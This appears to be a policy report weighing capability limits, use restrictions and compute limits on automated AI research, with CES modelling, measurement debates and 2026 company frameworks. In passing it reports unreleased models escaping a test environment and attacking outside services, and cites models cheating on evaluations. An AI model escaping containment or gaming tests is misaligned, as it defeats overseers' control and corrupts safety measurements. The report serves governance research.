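# Limiting automated AI research by model capability, by use or by compute

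## Automated AI research and the three places to limit it

Automated AI research is work that AI systems do to improve AI systems, with or without a person directing them. It includes ideas, code, experiments, training data and analysis. In the mid-1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any human could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. He called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". This loop is now usually called recursive self-improvement. By 2026 the leading AI companies were using their own models daily to build the next ones, and governments, companies and researchers had started to discuss agreements to slow or limit this process.

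An agreement of that kind can forbid models that are able to do AI research, restrict what owners use their models for, or ration the computation that the research runs on, whether people or models do the research. Each of these rules forbids things that the other two permit, which is easiest to see by following one cycle of the research.

### One turn of the research cycle

AI research starts with an idea, for example that training would be faster with a different rule for adjusting a model's internal numbers after each batch of text. An engineer writes the code, and the team runs a small experiment, comparing a few miniature models trained with the change to others trained without it. Ideas that survive go into a large run, the training of a full-size model on thousands of chips. The team then evaluates the model, testing what it can do and where it goes wrong. Next, the company's staff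 start using the model in their own work, which is called internal deployment. This often happens before public release, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which reports the findings of an expert workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. A company can therefore use a new model to help develop the next one before outsiders have seen it.

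Toner and colleagues distinguish research scientists, who choose hypotheses, design experiments and decide which projects get compute, from research engineers, who write and debug code, keep runs from crashing and build datasets. At the time of the workshop, AI systems helped most with engineering. One participant was using internal tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and reward), far more than he could have made alone. Companies also use models in bulk to filter training data and grade answers.

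A model is part of this cycle wherever an AI system does the thinking or writing. It is a file that someone trained and someone stores. The activity is what the model or a person does at a given step, such as proposing a change or launching a run. Every step uses compute, but in different amounts. An agent that writes code uses some for inference, which means running an already trained model. Experiments and training runs use more compute on top of that, and researchers disagree about how much the whole cycle is limited by compute rather than ideas.

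### What each limit forbids

Take an invented case. An engineer goes home at seven and leaves an agent, a model that works through a long task with tools, to speed up the company's training routine. By morning the agent has rewritten the routine, tried forty variants on 64 chips and left a version that trains a model to the same quality in 10% less time. If each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for eight hours, the night's experiments come to about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total measures the size of a computation.)

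A **capability limit** forbids building or holding a model whose ability to do AI research exceeds a stated level. If the agent's model exceeds that level, the company broke the rule when it trained the model weeks earlier, whether or not the agent did any work that night. Otherwise, the rule allows the agent's work that night, however much it achieved.

A **use restriction** leaves the model legal but limits the tasks it may be used for. The company may use the same agent to rewrite a bank's payment software. Using it to rewrite the training routine is either banned or allowed only within a quota, such as a set number of agent-hours a month, or only when an engineer approves each change.

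A **compute limit** bounds the computation available for AI research, whatever model or person uses it. The 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP count against the company's allowance, as does the agent's own inference. Forty variants that a human team launched by hand would count the same. The drafting matters a lot, because a cap on total research compute covers the night's computation, while a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP on any single training run would not affect it. The night's total is about 140,000 times smaller than that cap.

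| Variation on the case | Capability limit | Use restriction | Compute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model over the level rewrites the training routine | Breach | Breach | Breach only if over the allowance |
| The same model writes payment software for a customer | Breach | Lawful | Lawful, since this is not research compute |
| A model under the level rewrites the training routine | Lawful | Breach | Breach only if over the allowance |
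| Engineers with no AI help do the rewrite on the same chips | Lawful | Lawful | Breach only if over the allowance |

The table assumes a strict use restriction that allows no rationed use. It also assumes an agreed definition of AI research, which doesn't exist. Toner and colleagues count as automation any use of AI that accelerates AI research and development, including chip design. By that definition, a tool that completes lines of code for an engineer is already automation, and a use restriction worded the same way would affect nearly everyone in the company.

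### Verification and enforcement

Verification gives one party justified confidence that another is keeping the rules. Enforcement makes a party keep the rules, or stops it when it doesn't, through measures such as fines, a halt to chip deliveries or sanctions between states. Either can exist without the other. Inspectors with access to the data centre's job records might find the overnight rewrite by morning, but nothing would follow if no one had the power to punish it. A government might have full legal power to close the data centre but be unable to tell which of that night's ten thousand jobs were research.

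Verification is the less developed of the two on the technical side. In its 2026 report on the subject, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government and industry prototype verification technologies together and build one fully verifiable data centre, which implies that these technologies are not yet in service.

### How far automation had gone by late 2026

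Most of the figures come from the companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude models wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May, and that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic adds that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain, because lines of code measure quantity over quality. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company tried a more direct measure, the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", and put it at 26% for August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings.

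OpenAI announced the same month, in *Research acceleration*, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined research tasks worth a few days of a skilled researcher's time while people direct it and set the priorities. This claim too is based on the company's own measurement. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed a human to intervene. OpenAI's next target is an AI researcher by March 2028 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, 2026).

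The best outside measurement covers one company, Anthropic. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, had staff working there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026), METR accepts no payment for such work, though the companies give it access and free use of their models. The blogger thezvi quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the speedup to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

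The number behind that judgement comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This ratio is fairly uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a minor outlet's summary of the report, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses, and only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speedup at around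 twelve times. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. His argument is reasonable and will come up again under any agreement that relies on inspectors.

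Access did reveal a less certain estimate than the public one, though. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the company exceeded two, while METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A company and an evaluator with the same data could therefore disagree about whether a threshold had been crossed.

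Anthropic's model documentation gives lower figures. Its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at "at least" 1.5 times, by thezvi's account, and the later card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. The September figure is a floor, so it doesn't contradict METR, and METR said its estimate was higher than the Haiku card's because it included newer, unreleased models. Independent benchmarking and data on real work provide stronger contrary evidence. IFP notes that, as of August, benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup in capabilities. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which the real tasks that AI completes are far shorter than benchmark trends predict. The length of OpenAI's real tasks that AI completed at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than those trends predicted.

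Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that recent training methods reward answers that a machine can verify, which improves coding without improving the rest of research. He cites an experiment in which agents received the research questions of unpublished papers and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents managed the engineering but persisted with approaches that had plainly failed. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND paper of October, find no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. METR's evaluators, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded on 20 November that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are not only improving rapidly but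 also becoming harder to measure.

On balance, the evidence supports a real speedup at Anthropic, probably well above 1.3 times on tasks that are easy to check, though people still choose what to work on. Anthropic's staff told METR that the gains came primarily from AI assistance and that fully autonomous contributions were only starting to appear, so a rule that covered only autonomous research would have missed most of the acceleration so far.

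### Why limits are under discussion

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The request rests on three claims: that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace it is a good response. IFP examined these claims and found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation. The other two claims rest on qualitative arguments that IFP could not rule out. A more concrete argument came the same month, when unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked outside services, including the model-sharing company Hugging Face.

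Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the idea on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which urged the industry to improve its models more slowly. He proposed embedding outside evaluators in the companies, then coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, then cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it.

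Governments have done less. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China on advanced AI (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Four days later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each firm (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord offers the beginnings of verification but no enforcement, since it is voluntary and not binding in court.

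"Pacing" is still a vague term, and its supporters could mean any of the three limits. IFP proposes identifying the automated research activities that pose severe risks, setting thresholds for them, and encouraging any company that passes a threshold to move compute and staff into serving customers or into safety research. This is closest to a use restriction, with some rationing of research compute. In late November OpenAI published figures on how the perplexity of its models in pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, has improved over time. It asked other companies to do the same and proposed the figure as a pacing measure, according to thezvi, in *AI #196* (2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. A limit based on perplexity would apply to the model, as a capability limit does, but it would measure general skill at prediction,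 which is fairly different from the ability to do AI research.

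## How much research depends on compute and how much on the researcher

Capability limits and use restrictions reduce the labour AI systems contribute to research, while a compute limit reduces the number of experiments. Which approach slows research more depends on how well labour can substitute for experiments. If agents can work out by careful reasoning what a company would otherwise learn by training test models, a company with few chips and many agents will keep improving its models. If researchers have to try every idea on a large cluster, extra agents will spend most of their time waiting for chips.

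### A worked example

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function, a formula that turns two inputs into one output. Here L is research labour, from people and agents together, K is the compute available for experiments, and Y is research output:

Y = [a·K^r + (1 − a)·L^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight a sets how much each input matters. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. When σ is below 1 the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one limits output however plentiful the other is. When σ is above 1 they are substitutes. At exactly 1 the formula becomes K^a × L^(1 − a).

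Suppose the weights are equal and both inputs start at 1, so output is also 1. Agents then multiply labour by 100. These numbers are invented to illustrate how much output depends on σ.

| Research output | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour up 100-fold, experiment compute unchanged | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| Same labour, experiment compute cut to a tenth | 0.2 | 3.2 | 27 |
| Experiment compute and the agents' own chips cut to a tenth | 0.2 | 1 | 3 |
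| Use restriction returns labour to 1, no cut in compute | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With σ at 0.5, the formula simplifies to 1 ÷ (0.5/K + 0.5/L). A hundredfold increase in labour raises output from 1 to 1.98, and infinite labour would raise it only to 2. With σ at 2, the same hundredfold increase raises output to 30. If the company then loses nine tenths of its experiment compute, output falls only to 27, because labour replaces nearly all the missing experiments.

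If the cut also covers the chips that agents need for inference, labour falls from 100 to 10, and output falls to a tenth of what it was, whatever σ is. (The example ignores human staff, whose labour doesn't depend on chips.) A compute limit that covers both experiments and agents therefore has a fairly predictable effect. One that covers only experiments could slow research severely or hardly at all, depending on σ, which nobody has measured well.

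A capability limit and a use restriction both act on L, though a capability limit leaves the company free to run more copies of a weaker agent. A compute limit acts on K, and also on L if it covers the compute used to run the agents. The company can partly offset the use restriction in the table, because the restriction frees the chips that the agents were running on. If the company moves those chips to experiments and doubles K, output rises to between 1.3 and 1.5.

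### Estimates of the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first estimate of σ for AI companies. They used 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024, to measure how each company's ratio of research compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The ratio rose steeply, which gave a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34). On this estimate, labour and compute are strong substitutes, and a cap on experiments alone would do little to slow research.

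A second estimate counts experiments instead of raw compute. A realistic test of a new idea has to grow with the largest models, so this version divides research compute by training compute to get the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run. The estimated elasticity dropped to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments. The two results differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive.

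The data can't show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they accept that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The raw-compute estimate is also uncertain. It fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently, and a value below 1 indicates complements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a larger paper that both of them later co-wrote, calls these findings inconclusive. It also cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that research compute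 was a third of training compute.

The value of σ matters even more if AI systems can replace researchers completely, because better algorithms then let the same chips run more agents. In Whitfill and Wu's model, algorithm quality, A, improves at a rate proportional to A^φ × F^λ. F is the output of the CES formula, φ describes how past progress affects the difficulty of new progress, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel. If σ is above 1, progress on a fixed stock of chips becomes explosive when φ + λ exceeds 1, which earlier researchers considered possible. If σ is below 1, the fixed compute caps F, and an explosion requires φ alone to exceed 1. In that case human researchers could have started one without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

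Researchers at Epoch AI argued for a compute bottleneck by analogy with manufacturing, where one study estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. Tom Davidson responded in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a few months before Whitfill and Wu's paper. He calculated that, with that elasticity and equal weights on labour and compute, an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers could make AI software improve at most six times faster than today. Estimates from across the economy, roughly 0.45 to 0.87, imply ceilings between 2 and 100 times today's pace. Davidson finds any ceiling below 10 implausible, because abundant researchers could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the code.

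He also doubts that we can learn much about AI research from factory data. Most estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas automation could change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also account for additional workers but not for smarter or faster ones. Long-run estimates are higher because factories reorganise over years to use extra labour, and fast agents might reorganise a research programme in days or weeks. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so K can grow without new chips.

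A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments matter, and that these need more compute as models grow. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips over the past decade, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed.

Davidson's points about extrapolation are convincing. They also apply to Whitfill and Wu, who treat all researchers as equally able and assume that AI contributed no research labour before 2025. His ceiling of at least 10 is closer to an educated guess, based on conversations with AI researchers. He estimates that σ is most likely between about 0.83 and 1. He also gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone could at some point raise effective training compute (chips multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) at least 100,000-fold in under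 a year.

Even someone who accepts Davidson's case against a hard bottleneck should expect a tenfold cut in experiment compute to cancel most or all of the gain from automation. With σ at 0.83, the low end of his range, the hundredfold increase in labour from the example raises output to about 6, and the cut brings it back to about 1. With σ at 1, the high end, the cut reduces output from 10 to 3.2.

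More recent work hasn't settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that experimental compute could be a strong complement to research labour, and therefore a bottleneck, but leaves this out of its model.

### What past innovations needed

The compute used for earlier advances is more direct evidence. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in two openly released models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the computation behind the experiments in each innovation's original paper. About half took less than the training of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which took around 10²¹ FLOP. A cap of eight H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip, would also have permitted about half. The agent that worked overnight in the invented case used 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly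 as much as a typical published innovation. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine.

A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computation in total. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers didn't have to train a model to check that it still learned properly. But some needed many chips at once. One method for splitting a training run across machines used hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s, so a cap on the number of chips would have blocked it even though a cap on total operations would have allowed it.

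Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But his figures cover only the experiments in successful papers, so they omit failed attempts, later tests at larger scale, closed companies' unpublished work, and the training after pretraining, where companies now make many of their gains. Compute requirements are also rising. Among innovations that used a meaningful amount of compute, the total grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while the compute a dollar buys grew by a factor of about 1.3. If that trend continues, the median innovation in this group will use 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, a thousand times the GPT-2 level.

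DeepSeek-V3 is a popular example of progress on limited hardware. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares its 2.8 million chip-hours of training with the 30.8 million that Meta spent on the largest Llama 3.1 model, which performed about as well or worse. The comparison leaves out the research that came before training. Barnett estimates that DeepSeek used more than 10²³ FLOP to develop each of two methods that made the model efficient, a compressed form of the attention mechanism and a way of dividing a model into specialised parts. That is over a hundred times the GPT-2 level, so DeepSeek's success with fewer chips doesn't mean that a tight cap would have allowed the same research.

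Counting innovations also hides how much their effects differ. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without well-known improvements and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same performance. Together, the improvements they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.9. Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms cut it by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

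Scale seems to explain most of the difference. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 8-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one, and it reaches 352-fold when extrapolated to the size of training runs in 2023. The other large contributor was a better rule for dividing computation between a bigger model and more data, which gave a 3.7-fold gain at that size. Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a total gain of 3,360-fold. These two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. The rest of the 22,000-fold gain remains unexplained.

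Together with Barnett's figures, this result suggests that a major idea can take little compute to invent but a lot to benefit from. Google's researchers developed the Transformer on one machine, but a developer who had stayed at that scale would have gained little from it. Small experiments can also fail to show which ideas are worth pursuing, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites industry practitioners who report that many ideas work in small experiments and then scale poorly. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute growth, including regulatory ones, might slow algorithmic progress substantially, because they would make large gains harder to find and use. However, Scher adds that a cluster big enough for half of Barnett's innovations is also small enough to hide.

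Scale dependence also weakens Davidson's historical argument. If growing training runs produced most of the measured gains from ideas that researchers already had, progress could have stayed steady even as experiments became scarce. A compute cap that applied only to experiments would make good ideas harder to recognise but leave most of the payoff from existing ones in place, because that payoff depends on the size of the final training run.

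The extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments. Their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by current standards, and the methods studied stop at 2023, before companies put large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning. Cunningham and colleagues offer another reading of the same evidence, that researchers may have found methods that favour large scale because compute was growing and they had no reason to look for others. Under a lasting cap, they would look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. A compute limit might therefore slow progress sharply at first, then less as researchers adapt.

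### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether recursive self-improvement is strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating without more staff or compute. Their condition is that the product of three factors is above 1: how much algorithmic efficiency improves with research effort, how much research effort rises as models get more capable, and how much capability rises as algorithms get more efficient.

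They put the first factor at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put the third at 6.5, based on the relationship between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. One extra point on the index must therefore raise research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the evidence of any productivity gain was still inconclusive. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, which is below the 15% threshold, and the fourfold estimate is probably too high.

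The 9% is only slightly below the threshold. The highest estimate of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues list is tenfold a year. If that replaces threefold and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, which the 9% exceeds. The effect of each extra point is probably rising, too. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

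METR found evidence to the contrary when it had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found cheap improvements early, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Spending on human labour kept producing gains for longer, at roughly $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed. The agents' result comes from a single run on one narrow task, so it is weak evidence about research in general. If the pattern holds more widely, though, running 100 times as many agents provides much less than 100 times as much useful labour, and the gains in the worked example are too large at every value of σ.

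A feedback loop can matter for policy even if it is too weak to sustain itself. By Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, the speedup that METR estimated at Anthropic happened below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. An agreement that imposed limits only above that threshold would not have applied to any of this speedup.

Cunningham and colleagues also propose ways to measure how well labour replaces compute. In the best one, a company would give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare their progress, but this would be expensive. Varying AI labour instead of human labour would cost less. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be rough, and a company that expected limits on compute would have a reason to understate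 its need for it.

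## Forbidding models that can do AI research

Under a capability limit, an inspector has to test a particular model and decide whether it is legal. "Able to do AI research" is too vague a standard for that. A more workable clause, to give a hypothetical example, might ban any party from holding a model that succeeds at least half the time on tasks that take a skilled engineer 50 hours. The clause would also specify that examiners draw the tasks from an agreed set, run the model with agreed tools and an agreed budget, and count rule-breaking as failure. Changing any of these conditions can change the verdict on the same model. For example, the model will probably finish more tasks with better tools or a larger budget.

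If examiners test only finished models, the company will already have built the forbidden model by the time anyone finds out, so the drafters would want tests during training as well. They would also need a rule for what happens to a model found to exceed the limit, since it is hard to prove that no copy survives after the company deletes it.

### What to measure

The simplest option is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that a program can mark, such as making a piece of training code run faster. Benchmarks are cheap, and two inspectors who run the same one should get similar numbers. But once models score close to the maximum, the benchmark is saturated. It can't distinguish a good model from a much better one, and negotiators have to agree on a new test. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in the company's November 2026 post *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the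 benchmarks of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era were largely saturated around GPT-4.

A time horizon stays useful for longer, because testers can keep adding longer tasks. It is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR uses over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. It uses the model's successes and failures to estimate the task length at which the model's chance of finishing drops to 50%. The result is in hours, which are easier to negotiate over than points on a scale. But writing longer tasks and timing skilled people on them becomes slow and expensive once a single attempt takes a week.

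Benchmarks and time horizons only indirectly measure how much AI speeds up AI research, which is what an agreement is meant to address. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a rough research note, proposes measuring the speed itself. It treats AI as dangerous once it could make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23, and sets a warning sign at twice as fast. For example, if better methods halved the compute needed to train a model of a given ability every year in that period, the warning sign would be an eightfold reduction, or three years of progress at the old pace, within 18 months that is plausibly due to AI. Staff surveys and randomised trials of the AI tools would help establish whether AI was the cause. Under the proposal, a company that sees the warning sign should pause unless it has strong protections,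 including security good enough to stop a state from stealing the model.

Current measurements of how much AI speeds up research aren't precise enough for this. The speedups that METR considered plausible at Anthropic range from below the warning sign to the danger line. METR also compared against 2024–25, and a treaty would have to specify a baseline. Agents' activity is easier to count. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. But in the same data, agents rarely do high-level planning, and nobody knows how to convert agent-workdays into a rate of progress.

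How much a model speeds up research also depends on the company's staff, chips and habits, so the same model might double the pace at one company and do little at another. A speed-up is therefore a reasonable trigger for further duties but a poor way to define an illegal model.

OpenAI's proposed measure, perplexity, is a property of the model itself. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that came next. Pachocki reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began solving open problems in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the latest of the three. He expects more transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability is around 50%. He wants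 developers to agree on a limit that they won't cross until their ability to monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone.

He set no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone or who would verify it. OpenAI's later statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations and basing permission to pass the first threshold on how well people can monitor the models.

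The best argument against relying on perplexity is that the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Progress in those years came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models, so a limit set slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of it. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, greatly increases capability without improving perplexity.

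Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because the companies use different test data and split text into tokens differently. Microsoft avoided this problem by scoring its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, with the same tokens. It needed OpenAI's permission because the test set is internal code. Microsoft reported a score of 0.819, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Perplexity could still be a useful early warning for pretraining, where Pachocki expects AI to make fundamental advances, possibly as soon as 2027.

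Every measure so far requires a trained model to test, but a rule about training data can stop a forbidden model before it exists. In Scher's example, code may make up no more than 5% of the training data, and the finished model must also score below a threshold on AI research benchmarks. A model trained on little code is expected to be bad at the engineering in AI research. Inspectors would verify what data went into the training run and separate the code from the rest.

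The 5% figure is illustrative, and the rule has obvious weaknesses. It limits only code's share of the training data, so it allows 500 billion tokens of code in a corpus of 10 trillion and 2 trillion in a corpus of 40 trillion. A cap on the total could fix that. It is harder to decide whether to count programming textbooks, or the code that a model writes for itself during reinforcement learning. Scher also notes that methods for proving which data trained a model need more research before they can be used. And the rule would produce models that are bad at all programming, including work on the bank's payment software, unless developers find a way to remove research skill alone. Scher pairs the data rule with a benchmark ceiling, which seems right, because a low share of code makes research ability less likely but doesn't rule it out.

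### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

The leading companies already have their own versions of a capability limit. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it improves on what OpenAI's researchers had in 2024 by as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The only consequence the framework lists is tighter security, so crossing this threshold doesn't slow research.

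"Critical" means fully automated AI research, and a model reaches it by meeting either of two definitions. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is a model that causes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. The framework gives four weeks as an example, which implies that a generation took about twenty weeks in 2024. At Critical, OpenAI commits to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

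This wording dates from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to serious risks. In August the company announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that nobody could measure whether a model has crossed the Critical line. OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement, explain how to tell when two steps between models are equivalent, or specify how many months "several" is. It also gives no benchmark or method for identifying a superhuman research scientist. Even the best-measured trend is very uncertain. The post cites an Epoch AI estimate whose 95% interval for pretraining efficiency runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, so a fivefold acceleration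 might be hard to distinguish from measurement error.

The post also objects that the lagging indicator comes too late. If "several months" means six, a company running at five times the 2024 pace makes two and a half years' worth of progress before the rule applies. The post rounds this up to about three years to allow for the acceleration beforehand. According to the post, Anthropic used a twofold threshold. That threshold gives earlier warning, but it is within the range of METR's uncertainty about Anthropic.

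The complaint about measurability seems correct. OpenAI's definitions may be good enough to guide the judgement of a company's leaders, but a treaty party accused of crossing such a line could dispute every term in it. OpenAI may also adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards, provided that it acknowledges the change publicly, stays more protective than the competitor and judges that overall risk doesn't rise meaningfully. A similar clause in a treaty would let one party's violation loosen the rules for everyone.

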